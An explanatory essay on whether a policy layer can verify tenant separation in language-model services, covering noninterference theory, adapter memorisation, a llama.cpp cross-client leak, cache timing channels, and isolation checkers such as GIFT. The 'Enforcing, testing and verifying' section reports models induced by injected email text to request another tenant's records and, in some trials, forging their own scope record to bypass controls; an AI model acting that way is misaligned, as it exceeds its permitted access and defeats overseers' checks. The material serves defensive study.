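# Can an external policy layer verify tenant separation in an opaque language model?

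## Tenant separation and what a policy layer can observe

Tenant separation is the requirement that one customer's data have no unauthorised influence on what another customer receives from a computer system they share. These customers, called tenants, may be separate companies or departments of one company. The requirement is much older than language models, and engineers have well-tried ways of meeting it in databases and file servers. It is harder to meet with language models because a model can absorb information in training and reproduce it later without anyone opening a file.

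Suppose that two law firms, A and B, subscribe to the same drafting assistant. They often act for opposite sides of a deal, so nothing in B's files may shape what A's lawyers read. At the core of the assistant is a large language model, a program that computes from a given text how probable each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats. Billions of numbers, the weights, determine that computation. Training fixes them, and they are normally the same for every customer. While the model processes a particular text it produces a great many intermediate numbers, its activations. Most of these disappear once the answer is out, but the server keeps some in the KV cache, a store of attention data from text already processed, so that it need not recompute them for each new word. An engineer can print out all the weights and activations and still have no idea whether a client's name is in there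 somewhere. (Probes, small classifiers that predict some property from activations, are one attempt to do better.)

The vendor can adapt the model to legal work by fine-tuning, which *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) defines as continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a specific task. Fine-tuning may change all the weights, or it may leave them frozen and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the server attaches to the shared base model when needed. LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix it modifies. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a LoRA of rank 16 needs about 131,000. The vendor could train one adapter for each firm, or it could fine-tune a single set of weights on both firms' documents together, which is called pooled fine-tuning.

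The policy layer is software around the model that authenticates users, selects the data and models they may use, and filters or logs requests and answers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arrangement in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to data sources and tools. The model outputs a request, and the host application checks it against policy before passing it on, so the model never connects to a data source directly.

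### Four places where a firm's information can sit

Suppose one of B's partners wrote a memo about a pending merger. Once B uses the assistant, information from the memo can end up in four places, and what the policy layer can observe differs greatly between them.

| Place | What it can hold | What the policy layer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The question, the conversation so far, documents fetched for it | All of the text, because the policy layer assembles or forwards it |
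| Serving state | KV caches, saved conversations, requests in the same batch | Session identifiers and response times, seldom the contents |
| Adapter | Whatever training on B's documents left in the extra weights | The adapter's name and owner and each occasion of loading |
| Shared weights | Whatever pooled fine-tuning left in weights that serve everyone | The model's name and version, and a list of training documents if the trainer kept one |

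A policy layer can easily check the current context. If the memo appears in a prompt for firm A, the layer can read the memo and block it.

Software outside the policy layer manages serving state. Servers commonly batch requests from several users and run them through the model in one pass. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) notes that code outside the model handles the KV cache. Even if a policy layer authenticates both firms perfectly, it has no control over a mistake in that code. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of serving systems, concludes that confidentiality between tenants depends on more than authentication at the interface.

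Adapters and shared weights are equally unreadable, but an adapter is a separate file, so the policy layer can assign it an owner and refuse to load B's adapter for A. With shared weights, every answer A receives comes from the same weights, so there is no separate access to B's part for the policy layer to block. It could only refuse A the model altogether.

### Enforcing, testing and verifying

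*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy layer that shows how much "enforced", "tested" and "verified" differ as claims about tenant separation. People who buy such a system often hear these words used interchangeably.

In a common design, the model specifies which tenant's records to search, and the service checks that the user has rights to that tenant. This check can work as intended and still fail to keep tenants apart. Suppose a contractor administers the assistant for both law firms, A and B, and so has rights to both. While the contractor is working for A, an email in the context contains text that induces the model to request B's records. The check passes because the contractor is allowed to read them. In Baig and colleagues' experiment, models made such an out-of-scope request in 26 of 41 trials with a plausible pretext, and a correctly working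 check let all 26 through.

The remedy is to enforce the boundary outside the model's control. Baig and colleagues removed the tenant from the arguments that the model can supply and took it from a cryptographically signed credential instead. They applied the filter below the model, either in the database or in one module through which every query must pass. The model then has no way to express a request for another tenant's records, whatever text it has read. This holds only if the model cannot bypass the interface, which it did in 12 of 56 trials by forging the record of its own scope, a record it had permission to write.

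Baig and colleagues write that passing a number of trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility". A thousand independent trials without a leak are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with leaks in as many as one in about 330 requests. That bound assumes that real requests resemble the trials, and requests from an attacker looking for a leak will not.

Verifying a rule means showing that it holds in every case the stated assumptions allow. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) made this the last of four steps: find out what security a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model satisfies the requirement. They added that someone must also check that the running code matches the design. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not gone this far. Their argument rests on four assumptions, and they present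 it as motivation for a machine-checked proof. It covers only what the language model can fetch from a database, not what its weights already contain.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer made their lasting contribution to the second of those four steps, the formal requirement. They called this requirement noninterference, and it is met when nothing one group of users does affects what another group can see.

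For the law firms, let $a$ stand for everything that A submits, $b$ for everything that B submits, and $\mathrm{Out}_A(a,b)$ for everything that A receives. B does not interfere with A if

$$\mathrm{Out}_A(a,b)=\mathrm{Out}_A(a,b')\quad\text{for every } a,\ b \text{ and } b'.$$

A's output is the same for every possible input from B. If the model picks its words at random, the probabilities of A's outputs are the same instead.

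The original definition has a slightly different form. It requires that, for any sequence of commands from all users, what the observing user sees stays the same when the commands of the group that must not interfere are deleted. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls the deletion a purge and describes the observer's next command as an experiment. Information has flowed if any request from A gets a different answer after the full history than after the purged one. The two forms are equivalent. If A's output always equals the output with B's commands deleted, then any two inputs from B give A equal outputs. The converse holds as long as silence counts as one of B's possible inputs.

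The definition covers only what is counted as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function includes everything the system gives a user. If an engineer counts only the answer's text as output, a system can meet the definition even though its response times depend on B's activity. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude inference from information that a user is allowed to have, so a lawyer at A who guesses B's strategy from public filings does not violate the definition.

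### Why one observed run is not enough

Suppose A asks what break-up fee is usual in a merger of a certain size, and the assistant answers 3 percent. The policy layer has logged the request, the answer and the documents it supplied, none of which were B's. Did B's memo, which also mentions 3 percent, influence the answer?

One assistant could derive the figure from public filings, while another could have B's memo in its weights and repeat the number in it. Both would produce the same log for this request, so no analysis of the log could tell them apart. If B's memo had said 4 percent, the first assistant would still have answered 3 percent and the second would have answered 4 percent. The log can't show this difference because that run never took place.

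Clarkson and Schneider (2009) generalize this in *Hyperproperties*. They describe a system as the set of its possible runs. Some policies are conditions on each run separately. Access control, for example, requires every operation in a run to be consistent with the requester's rights, which an auditor can check by reading a log line by line. Noninterference is a condition on the whole set, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system has. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions on the whole set hyperproperties. One of their examples is a harmless system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second system leaks the secret bit by always outputting it, but the first system could also have produced each of those outputs.

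In a deterministic system, two runs refute noninterference if A sends the same requests in both, B's inputs differ, and A gets different answers. Pairs of runs with matching answers to A confirm it only if they cover every possible input. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) quantifies the limit on single runs: a monitor that reads one transcript can reach a balanced accuracy of at most $\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of transcripts with and without a leak. TV is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

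Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms, including firewalls and most operating-system protections, that monitor a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism has information only about the current run, not about alternative runs. Schneider proved that it can enforce access control but cannot exactly enforce the absence of information flow. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the absence of flow and applies to each run separately. For example, a policy layer could enforce the rule "Never put a document of B's into a prompt for A." Stricter rules also forbid harmless runs, up to the extreme of a rule that forbids every run.

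The substitute rule delivers noninterference only if it closes every path from B to A. Rushby shows that this can be proved from three facts about single steps of the system: states that look alike to A give A the same output, they still look alike after the same action, and an action of B's leaves A's view unchanged. Induction over the length of the run extends the result to whole runs. A claim about infinitely many pairs of runs can therefore be proved by checking individual operations, which is why proofs of isolation are feasible for some parts of a server. Küchler and colleagues, for example, prove noninterference between requests in one batch by analysing the model's graph of operations, without interpreting its weights.

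If training on B's documents counts as an action of B's, pooled fine-tuning violates Rushby's third condition, because the training changes the weights that produce A's answers.

### The comparison for training

To cover training, the definition has to compare models as well as requests. Let $T(D)$ be the weights that result from training on data $D$, let $D_B$ be firm B's documents, and let $D$ be everything else. B's documents have no influence on A through training if

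$$\mathrm{Out}_A\big(a;\,T(D\cup D_B)\big)=\mathrm{Out}_A\big(a;\,T(D)\big)\quad\text{for every request } a.$$

Training involves random choices too, so here again the equality is between probabilities.

Under a strict reading, almost any pooled fine-tuning violates this. Each training document shifts the weights a little, so even a general improvement in contract style that comes partly from B's documents counts as an influence. It is usually more useful to ask how large the difference is and whether it carries any information that B would mind A knowing.

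Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that some training methods provide, limits the difference. In its basic form, it requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor for one document is about 1.11. But A and B care about a whole firm's files, and for a group of $k$ records the limit rises to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For a hundred documents, that is a factor of about 22,000, which is too large to provide any real protection. Protecting a large group requires so much randomness that Bhatt and colleagues consider the resulting model impractical to use.

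The larger difficulty for a policy layer is that it does not have $T(D)$. Clarkson and Schneider's observer can reset and rerun the system at any time. A policy layer can do something similar with prompts by resending a question with different documents attached, but it cannot undo the model's fine-tuning and repeat it without B's files. Inspecting the answers does not make up for the missing model. Bhatt and colleagues point out that data-loss-prevention tools, which scan outgoing text for sensitive patterns, cannot determine whether an answer derives from training data that the user is not allowed to see. For example, a paraphrase of B's negotiating position contains no pattern for these tools to match.

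Someone who controls training can make the comparison. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) did so on a small scale in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained an adapter on 2,000 addition problems and found that it predicted the answers to those problems better than the answers to 2,000 others left out of training, by 215 bits. Some of that advantage could have come from how the problems happened to be divided, so they also trained control adapters on additions from neither half. These showed a 22-bit advantage on the same division. The remaining 193 bits are information about the particular training examples. The experiment needed the base model, the training data, suitable substitute data and the means to train again, and a policy layer normally has none of these. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data that is meant to work without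 them.

### Capacity is no safeguard

Even a small adapter may be able to hold a firm's secrets. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information models of a given size can store. They trained small GPT-type models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (a parameter is one trainable number), on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if the trained model allows a sequence to be encoded in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from stored information about that sequence. As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per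 parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the estimate for an adapter with 42 million parameters, about the size of a rank-16 LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, is about 151 million bits, or 19 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the models that Morris and colleagues measured had less than half as many parameters as the adapter and were complete models trained from scratch, whereas an adapter works through a frozen model.

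Tan and colleagues have since applied the method to adapters. On a base model of 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their rank and which layers they modified. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits. At these rates, the 42-million-parameter adapter would hold 10 to 18 megabytes, though this is still an extrapolation to a larger size. Both teams regard their figures as lower bounds, since longer or better training might store more. Capacity per parameter also varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random text and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the same adapter would hold about 4 megabytes, enough for roughly 700,000 words of uncompressed plain English.

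These are upper limits, and ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of the capacity. The adapter in the addition experiment had 2.2 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it had room for more than 4 million bits, but it stored 193 bits about its examples. Secrets are short, though. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues placed random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among the training records and trained on the data three times. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, the adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. A reinforcement-learning method that rewarded the model's own correct guesses stored nothing, because the model never guessed an identifier. A law firm that fine-tunes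 on its past documents is using supervised fine-tuning, and a client number that appears in sixteen of them needs about 24 bits in an adapter with room for tens of millions.

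## Shared model servers: a test that failed and two systems that prove isolation

In September 2026, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* reported a direct test of whether one client of a model server can obtain another client's conversation. The test used llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. A llama.cpp server can handle several clients at once, and its operator can turn on a feature that saves a conversation's state and restores it later, so that the model does not have to process the whole text again.

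In each trial, two clients with separate valid keys shared one server. The first client saved a conversation containing a random identifier that stood in for a secret. The second client then requested that conversation, and the server restored it in all 200 trials, 50 on each of four models. When the model was made to continue the restored conversation, it repeated the identifier in 126 of the 200 trials, though the count depended heavily on the model.

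| Model | Other client's state restored | Secret repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

This happened because the server checked that the second client had a valid key (authentication), but not that the client owned the saved conversation (authorisation). Law firm A could have retrieved a conversation saved by law firm B while both firms were properly logged in.

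### The 74 crossings that left no trace in the answer

In 74 of the 200 trials, the second client's session was running on the first client's state, but the answer contained no identifier. A tester who looked only at the answers would have recorded that separation held in those trials. The server restores the state before the model produces any text, and whether the identifier then appears depends on how the model happens to continue. The researchers therefore report the two counts separately and warn against reading the lower one as partial protection.

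The Phi-4 result is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on output tests. At a leak rate of 1 in 50, a tester who runs 20 trials will see no leak about two times in three. That tester could easily approve the server, and the operator could then, without changing the server's code, load Gemma, which repeated the secret every time.

An ordinary monitor might have caught fewer than 126. The researchers counted an identifier if it appeared in either the final answer or the separate field where some models first write out their reasoning. They note that Qwen and Phi-4 in particular may put recovered information in the reasoning field, so a filter that reads only the final answer could miss it. They also counted only exact matches, which suits a random identifier but would miss a paraphrased secret.

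The first client may still have influenced the other 74 answers. Checking this would require repeating each request without the restored state and comparing the answers word for word, which the study did not do.

Checking the restoration itself is much simpler. A policy layer in front of the server could do this, because requests to save and restore conversations pass through it. It could record which firm saved each conversation and refuse to restore it for anyone else, much as Baig and colleagues took the tenant's identity from a signed credential rather than from the model's request. But whoever writes the policy layer has to know that the server does not check who owns a saved conversation.

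Some of the server's state never appears in a request. In another experiment, the researchers ran twelve tenants' sessions one after another and then searched the server's memory. They found text from 11 of the 12 tenants, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 megabytes. Ordinary steps such as parsing the request and filling in the chat template had each made copies, which remained in memory after the program released it. A patch that wiped selected structures reduced the total to 78 copies and about 3.35 megabytes, but 11 tenants were still exposed because the patch did not reach every copy. Speed was not the obstacle, since wiping the KV cache added less than 0.6 percent to response time.

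A client needs access to the server's memory to read this residue, so the residue does not violate tenant separation by itself. But a later bug in the server could expose text from sessions that ended long before, and a policy layer that receives only requests and answers cannot detect whether the text is there.

### Leakage through shared caches

A cache stores results so that a program can avoid repeating work. Sharing a cache saves the most work when many users need the same thing, but it also puts tenant separation at risk. A faulty cache can return one tenant's data to another, and even a cache that works as designed can disclose information through its response times.

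ChatGPT had a failure of the first sort in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, some users could see titles from another active user's chat history, and perhaps the first message of a newly created conversation. The bug was in an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache of user information. When a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its data could stay in the connection and go to the next, unrelated request. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the type the server expected, and the server accepted it as valid. The same bug may have exposed payment-related details, though never full card numbers, of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had actually reached anyone else.

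The language model played no part in this, so even a perfect account of what was in its weights would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the library and added a redundant check that data from the cache matches the requesting user. The llama.cpp server lacked this kind of ownership check.

Leakage through speed is harder to notice because every answer is correct. Many prompts begin with the same text, so a server can keep the KV cache for an opening it has processed and reuse it when a later prompt starts the same way. The model then produces its first word sooner. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, the first word took 20 to 318 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache and 786 to 2,998 milliseconds when it was not, depending on the model. The two sets of times did not overlap on any model, even over a real internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. In simulations,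 they remained perfectly separable until the random variation in network delay grew well beyond 100 milliseconds.

A client who shares such a cache can therefore learn from response times whether someone has already submitted a particular opening. A or B could learn this way that the other is working from a certain draft. An output filter can't detect this leak, because the answers to A contain none of B's words. Separate caches for each tenant would remove the signal, but the server would have to process common openings once per tenant.

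A shared service can also connect tenants even if it was never meant to hold their data. ChatGPT runs users' code in containers that are meant to be isolated from one another. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* described a gap in this isolation that the security firm Check Point had found. All the containers could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and one account's container could read notes that another account's container had attached to a package. In Check Point's demonstration, email from one account reached another account's session. The channel was already closed when Check Point completed its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the service.

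Inspecting each container separately would have revealed nothing wrong, because the path between tenants ran through a third component. Ruling out all such paths requires tracing the data through every component that touches it. Two research groups have done this for parts of a model server.

### Labels that follow each user's data

The Batch Isolation Checker, a program by Küchler and colleagues, checks before deployment whether a model keeps requests in the same batch isolated from each other. The server processes these requests as rows of the same tables of numbers, so they stay isolated only if the model never combines numbers from different rows. Küchler and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found certain mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, break this isolation by accident.

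The checker works on the model's computation graph, which lists every operation the model performs, such as additions and matrix multiplications, and shows where each result goes next. An engineer can follow a number through the graph without knowing what the number represents.

The checker first gives each user in the batch an ownership label, which marks the values that user's data may have influenced. Every number in A's input gets label 1 and every number in B's gets label 2. It stores the labels in shadow tensors, which are tables of the same shape as the model's own but with a label in place of each number. The weights get a neutral label, which stands for no user. The checker also records the expected result, which is that A's part of the output carries only label 1 and B's part only label 2.

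For each operation in the graph, it then works out the labels of the result from the labels of the inputs. An operation on a single number keeps that number's label. An addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds, and a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each entry of the result. Operations that only rearrange a table rearrange the labels in the same way. Operations that use one number to decide which other number to fetch need their own rules, because if B's data determines which of A's numbers is fetched, the result depends on both firms.

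Küchler and colleagues realised that the checker only has to distinguish values that depend on no user, on one user, or on more than one. For each number in the model's tables, it is therefore enough to store the smallest and largest labels of the users who may have influenced it. If the labels are equal, exactly one user is involved, and if they differ, there are at least two. Storing the full set of users instead would take 64 bits per number in a batch of 64 users.

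When two values meet, with smallest labels $m_1$ and $m_2$ and largest labels $M_1$ and $M_2$, the result gets

$$(m_1,M_1)\star(m_2,M_2)=\big(\min(m_1,m_2),\ \max(M_1,M_2)\big).$$

The neutral label is the pair $(+\infty,-\infty)$. It changes nothing it meets, because every label is smaller than $+\infty$ and larger than $-\infty$.

Suppose A's input contains the number 4, B's contains the number 6, and the model multiplies each by a weight of 0.5. A badly designed model would then add the two products.

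| Operation | Value | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A's number times the weight | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | (1, 1) |
| B's number times the weight | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | (2, 2) |
| Sum of the two products | 2 + 3 = 5 | (1, 2) |
| Sum minus B's product | 5 − 3 = 2 | (1, 2) |

The third row adds numbers labeled 1 and 2. The minimum label is 1 and the maximum is 2, so the sum is marked as mixed. No later operation can undo this, since further combination can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum. If a third user's number, with label 3, were added, the pair would become (1, 3). It would no longer show that user 2 was involved, but it would still show that the sum is mixed, which is all the checker needs.

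In the final comparison, if the value in the fourth row ends up in A's output, the checker finds (1, 2) instead of the expected (1, 1) and flags the model.

That verdict is a false alarm, because subtracting B's product removes B's influence, and A gets 2 whatever B submits. The labels record what may have influenced a value, and the checker does not use algebra to test whether that influence cancels. It can therefore reject a harmless model, as can any stricter rule of the kind Schneider described.

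The trade-off is worthwhile here because a single pass through the graph covers every possible pair of inputs of a given size. The labels in the example would have been the same if A had submitted 40 and B 600, whereas output tests can only sample from an unlimited number of possible requests. Ordinary software rarely allows such complete coverage because its data can send it down too many different branches, so tools that track labels through it can usually only search for leaks. Küchler and colleagues can prove that there is no leak because the graphs they analyse have so little branching.

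### A survey of 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on ONNX models from a public collection on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. ONNX is a standard file format that includes the computation graph. They took 519 repositories with suitable licences, containing 1,680 distinct files that totalled about a terabyte. The checker proved 361 of these files free of leakage between users in a batch and found leakage in 269.

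The remaining 1,050 files received neither verdict. To reach one, the checker needs a valid graph in which every table has a fixed size, an identifiable division of inputs and outputs between users, and a label rule for every operation in the model. New operations appear all the time, and the paper describes full coverage as difficult. The survey is therefore better evidence that such proofs are feasible for real models than of how common leakage is.

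The leaks in all 269 models came from the same operation, DynamicQuantizeLinear. Quantisation means storing numbers less precisely to save memory and time. This operation converts a table of numbers into whole numbers from 0 to 255, using a scale set by the smallest and largest values in the entire table, which in a batch contains every user's numbers.

Suppose A's and B's numbers all lie between −1 and 1. Each of the 255 steps is then about 0.008 wide, and A's value of 0.5 is rounded to 0.502. If B's request instead contains a 9, the range runs from −1 to 9, each step is about 0.039 wide, and A's 0.5 becomes 0.510. A's number has changed because of something B submitted, which violates noninterference even though no text has moved from one firm to the other. The leak seems unintentional, and Küchler and colleagues think it may be difficult to exploit. An output test would probably miss it,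 since a rounding difference this small will seldom change which word the model outputs.

The analysis took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors, even for the most complex models, and each model needs it only once. Anyone with the file can run the analysis, but a law firm that reaches a model only over the internet doesn't have it and would have to take the vendor's word for the result.

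The checker's certificates also have limits. Each proof in the survey holds for one fixed set of input sizes. A model could pass at the tested size and leak at another, so Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every variant that goes into production. The current tool cannot handle models whose table sizes depend on the data or that build their graph as they run. The proofs do not cover timing channels.

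The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, that the server sends each answer to the right user, and that software outside the graph manages the KV cache without leaks. The llama.cpp server violated the last assumption in all 200 trials, so a certified model on that server would have been just as exposed.

### GIFT: tracking ownership while the server runs

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite assumption, that the serving software may be faulty or even controlled by an attacker. vLLM, one of the most widely used serving programs, has 146,000 lines of code, loads 244 libraries and received about 7,500 changes in a year. Shi and colleagues counted 31 publicly reported vulnerabilities in it. Nobody will prove a program this large and fast-changing correct before its next version comes out.

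GIFT, short for GPU Information Flow Tracking, relies on a division of labour inside model servers. The serving program runs on ordinary processors and decides which requests to process, when, and where in memory to put the data. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do the calculations on the data. The serving program can therefore schedule a request without being able to read it.

GIFT encrypts everything the serving program handles, with a different key for each user. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens, the word fragments a model works with, and encrypts each one before sending it. The serving program can still join, split and queue the encrypted tokens, but only the monitor can decrypt them. The monitor is a small trusted program of 5,600 lines that runs in a separate virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs. If the serving program labels B's data as A's, the monitor tries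 A's key and the decryption fails.

A policy-layer filter that reads prompts or searches answers for client names needs plain text. Under GIFT, it would therefore have to run either on the firm's own side, before encryption, or inside the monitor. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this implication.

Encryption protects data on its way to the GPU, but the GPU has to process it unencrypted, so a misdirected calculation could still mix two users' data. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on a compromised copy of vLLM without GIFT. When two users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob at the same time, the model greeted both as Alice.

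To prevent this, GIFT records who owns each section of GPU memory and updates the record as calculations proceed. The conventional method is to add tracking instructions to every program that runs on the GPU. An earlier system that did this slowed applications by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7, which no commercial service would accept. GIFT instead does most of the tracking work in advance.

Programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, and each performs one kind of step, such as multiplying two matrices. A language model needs only a limited number of kernels, and they contain few branches. For each kernel, Shi and colleagues drew a graph by hand showing which inputs can affect which outputs. They checked the graph by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of specific values to cover whole classes of inputs at once. They then used the checked graph to derive a rule for updating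 the ownership records. Their library has rules for 29 families of kernels, which can be reused for other models.

One such kernel adds the same list of weights to every row of a table in which each row belongs to one user. For this kernel, GIFT confirms that the list consists of model parameters, looks up the owner of each input row, and assigns the corresponding output row to the same owner. Tracking every instruction for every number would take $7 \times B \times H$ operations, where $B$ is the number of rows and $H$ is the length of a row. GIFT's rule takes $2B+1$. With 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is 65 operations instead of more than a million.

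For a kernel that adds two tables, the rule requires corresponding rows to have the same owner. If the serving program tries to add one of A's rows to one of B's, the monitor blocks the kernel from launching. The checker would have treated this as combining labels 1 and 2 and rejected the whole model in advance, whereas GIFT stops only that operation.

The monitor applies the rules on an ordinary processor while the GPU is still running earlier kernels, so the tracking adds almost no delay. Before results leave the GPU, the monitor waits until the calculations reach the point that the ownership records already cover, then encrypts each result with its owner's key. If the serving program sends A's answer to B by mistake, B cannot read it. The monitor also blocks reads from memory that has no recorded owner, which prevents old data left in GPU memory from being exposed. It controls the order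 in which kernels use the same memory, because otherwise B's data could overwrite A's after the monitor had recorded A as the owner.

When GPU memory runs short, the monitor can move KV caches, along with their ownership records, into its own protected memory. The wrong restoration in llama.cpp should fail with this monitor because the server would have to combine A's new words with B's cached data to continue B's conversation for A, and the monitor would block that.

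### What GIFT costs and what it takes on trust

Shi and colleagues built GIFT into two serving programs, vLLM and DistServe, changing fewer than 120 lines in each. They also built GIFT-CC, a version for customers who do not trust the machines' operator either. It runs the monitor and the GPU in hardware-protected environments, and users can confirm remotely that the protection is on.

| System | Largest loss of throughput |
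|---|---|
| GIFT on DistServe | 2.3% |
| GIFT on vLLM | 4.1% |
| GIFT-CC on vLLM | 3.2% |
| GIFT-CC on DistServe | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | 10.7% |

Throughput is the amount of work a server completes in a given time, and each comparison is with the unmodified program. Most of the throughput lost with GIFT-CC is due to the hardware protection, not the tracking. Compared with the same serving programs already running in protected hardware, GIFT-CC reduced throughput by at most 2.4 percent, or 2.1 percent with speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several words ahead and the main model checks them.

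If every piece of user data can have only one owner, two tenants whose prompts begin with the same text cannot share the KV cache for that text. Shi and colleagues do not list this kind of sharing among the features switched on in their measurements, so a service that now saves a lot of work this way could lose more performance than these figures show.

Shi and colleagues measure the speed but argue for the security, explaining why the monitor would stop each kind of attack they consider. The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on more than the monitor's 5,600 lines of code. GIFT-CC also relies on a cut-down Linux kernel of about a million lines, a GPU driver of 1.4 million, and other NVIDIA software whose size is not public. GIFT relies on the operating system and the software that separates the virtual machines as well.

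The rules are also not checked directly against the GPU kernels. The symbolic execution tool cannot read GPU code, so Shi and colleagues translated each kernel into C++, partly by hand, and checked the translation. When a kernel's source code is unavailable, the rules have to come from samples of its behaviour, and Shi and colleagues accept that such rules may miss a flow. This only partly meets Goguen and Meseguer's old requirement that someone check the running code against the design. Like the Batch Isolation Checker, GIFT excludes timing and other side channels, so the leak through response times would need a separate remedy under either system.

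### The neutral label for weights

Both systems treat the weights as belonging to no tenant. The Batch Isolation Checker gives them the neutral label, and GIFT's monitor assigns them to "parameter", a special owner whose data may combine with anyone's.

Now suppose the vendor has fine-tuned the model on documents from both firms, and the weights now encode B's break-up fee of 3 percent. When A asks about break-up fees, the model answers with B's figure. That answer was computed from A's request, which has label (1, 1), and the weights, which have the neutral label, so it is also labeled (1, 1). The checker therefore certifies the model, and GIFT encrypts B's secret with A's key and delivers it to A.

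Neither system has malfunctioned. Let $W$ stand for the weights. What a proof of isolation between requests establishes is that

$$\mathrm{Out}_A(a,b;\,W)=\mathrm{Out}_A(a,b';\,W)\quad\text{for every } a,\ b \text{ and } b',$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are things that B might submit to the running server. The same $W$ appears on both sides. If training on B's documents helped to produce $W$, their influence is present on both sides too, and the equation holds regardless of how much of B's memo the model can recite. Only a comparison with a model trained without B's documents would detect that influence.

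Labelling the weights correctly would not fix this. After pooled fine-tuning, almost every adjusted weight would carry the label (1, 2), and so would every answer to either firm. The checker would reject both a harmless model and one that quotes the memo, so its verdict would not help anyone decide whether A may use the assistant.

Labels would be more useful if the vendor trained a separate adapter for each firm. The shared base model, trained on neither firm's documents, could keep its neutral label, while B's adapter would carry label 2. If the server applied that adapter to a request from A, the first multiplication would combine values labeled 1 and 2. Neither group of researchers has built this. It would require an accurate record of whose documents were used to train the base model and each adapter, but no new theory.

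## Microsoft Copilot Tuning: access rules applied before training

After pooled fine-tuning, an ownership label on the weights is correct but useless, because it marks every answer as mixed. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft avoid this problem by deciding who may use a model before training it, while the documents are still separate files with known readers. Under their rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its tuning data.

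Let $S$ be the set of documents that go into the tuning and $R(u)$ the set that user $u$ may read. The policy layer lets $u$ use the model only if

$$S\subseteq R(u).$$

To check this, the layer needs a list of the documents and, for each one, the access control list that records who may open it. File systems such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, already keep these lists. The condition does not involve the weights, so it is the best available argument that a policy layer can guarantee separation for a model it cannot read.

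### Why the content of the weights stops mattering

Even if the model had memorised every tuning document and printed any of them on request, a user who passes the check could already have opened the same files. Everything that tuning added to the weights came from documents this user may read, so with enough computing power the user could have done the tuning alone. This holds regardless of how many bits the model stores or whether anyone could find them.

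The rule also gives a policy layer a model trained without B's documents, which it would otherwise lack. Any model that A's lawyers may use was trained without the files they are forbidden to read, so rewriting all of those files would not change its weights.

A model may still make it easy to combine facts from thousands of files that nobody would have read together. This is not a leak under either the rule or noninterference.

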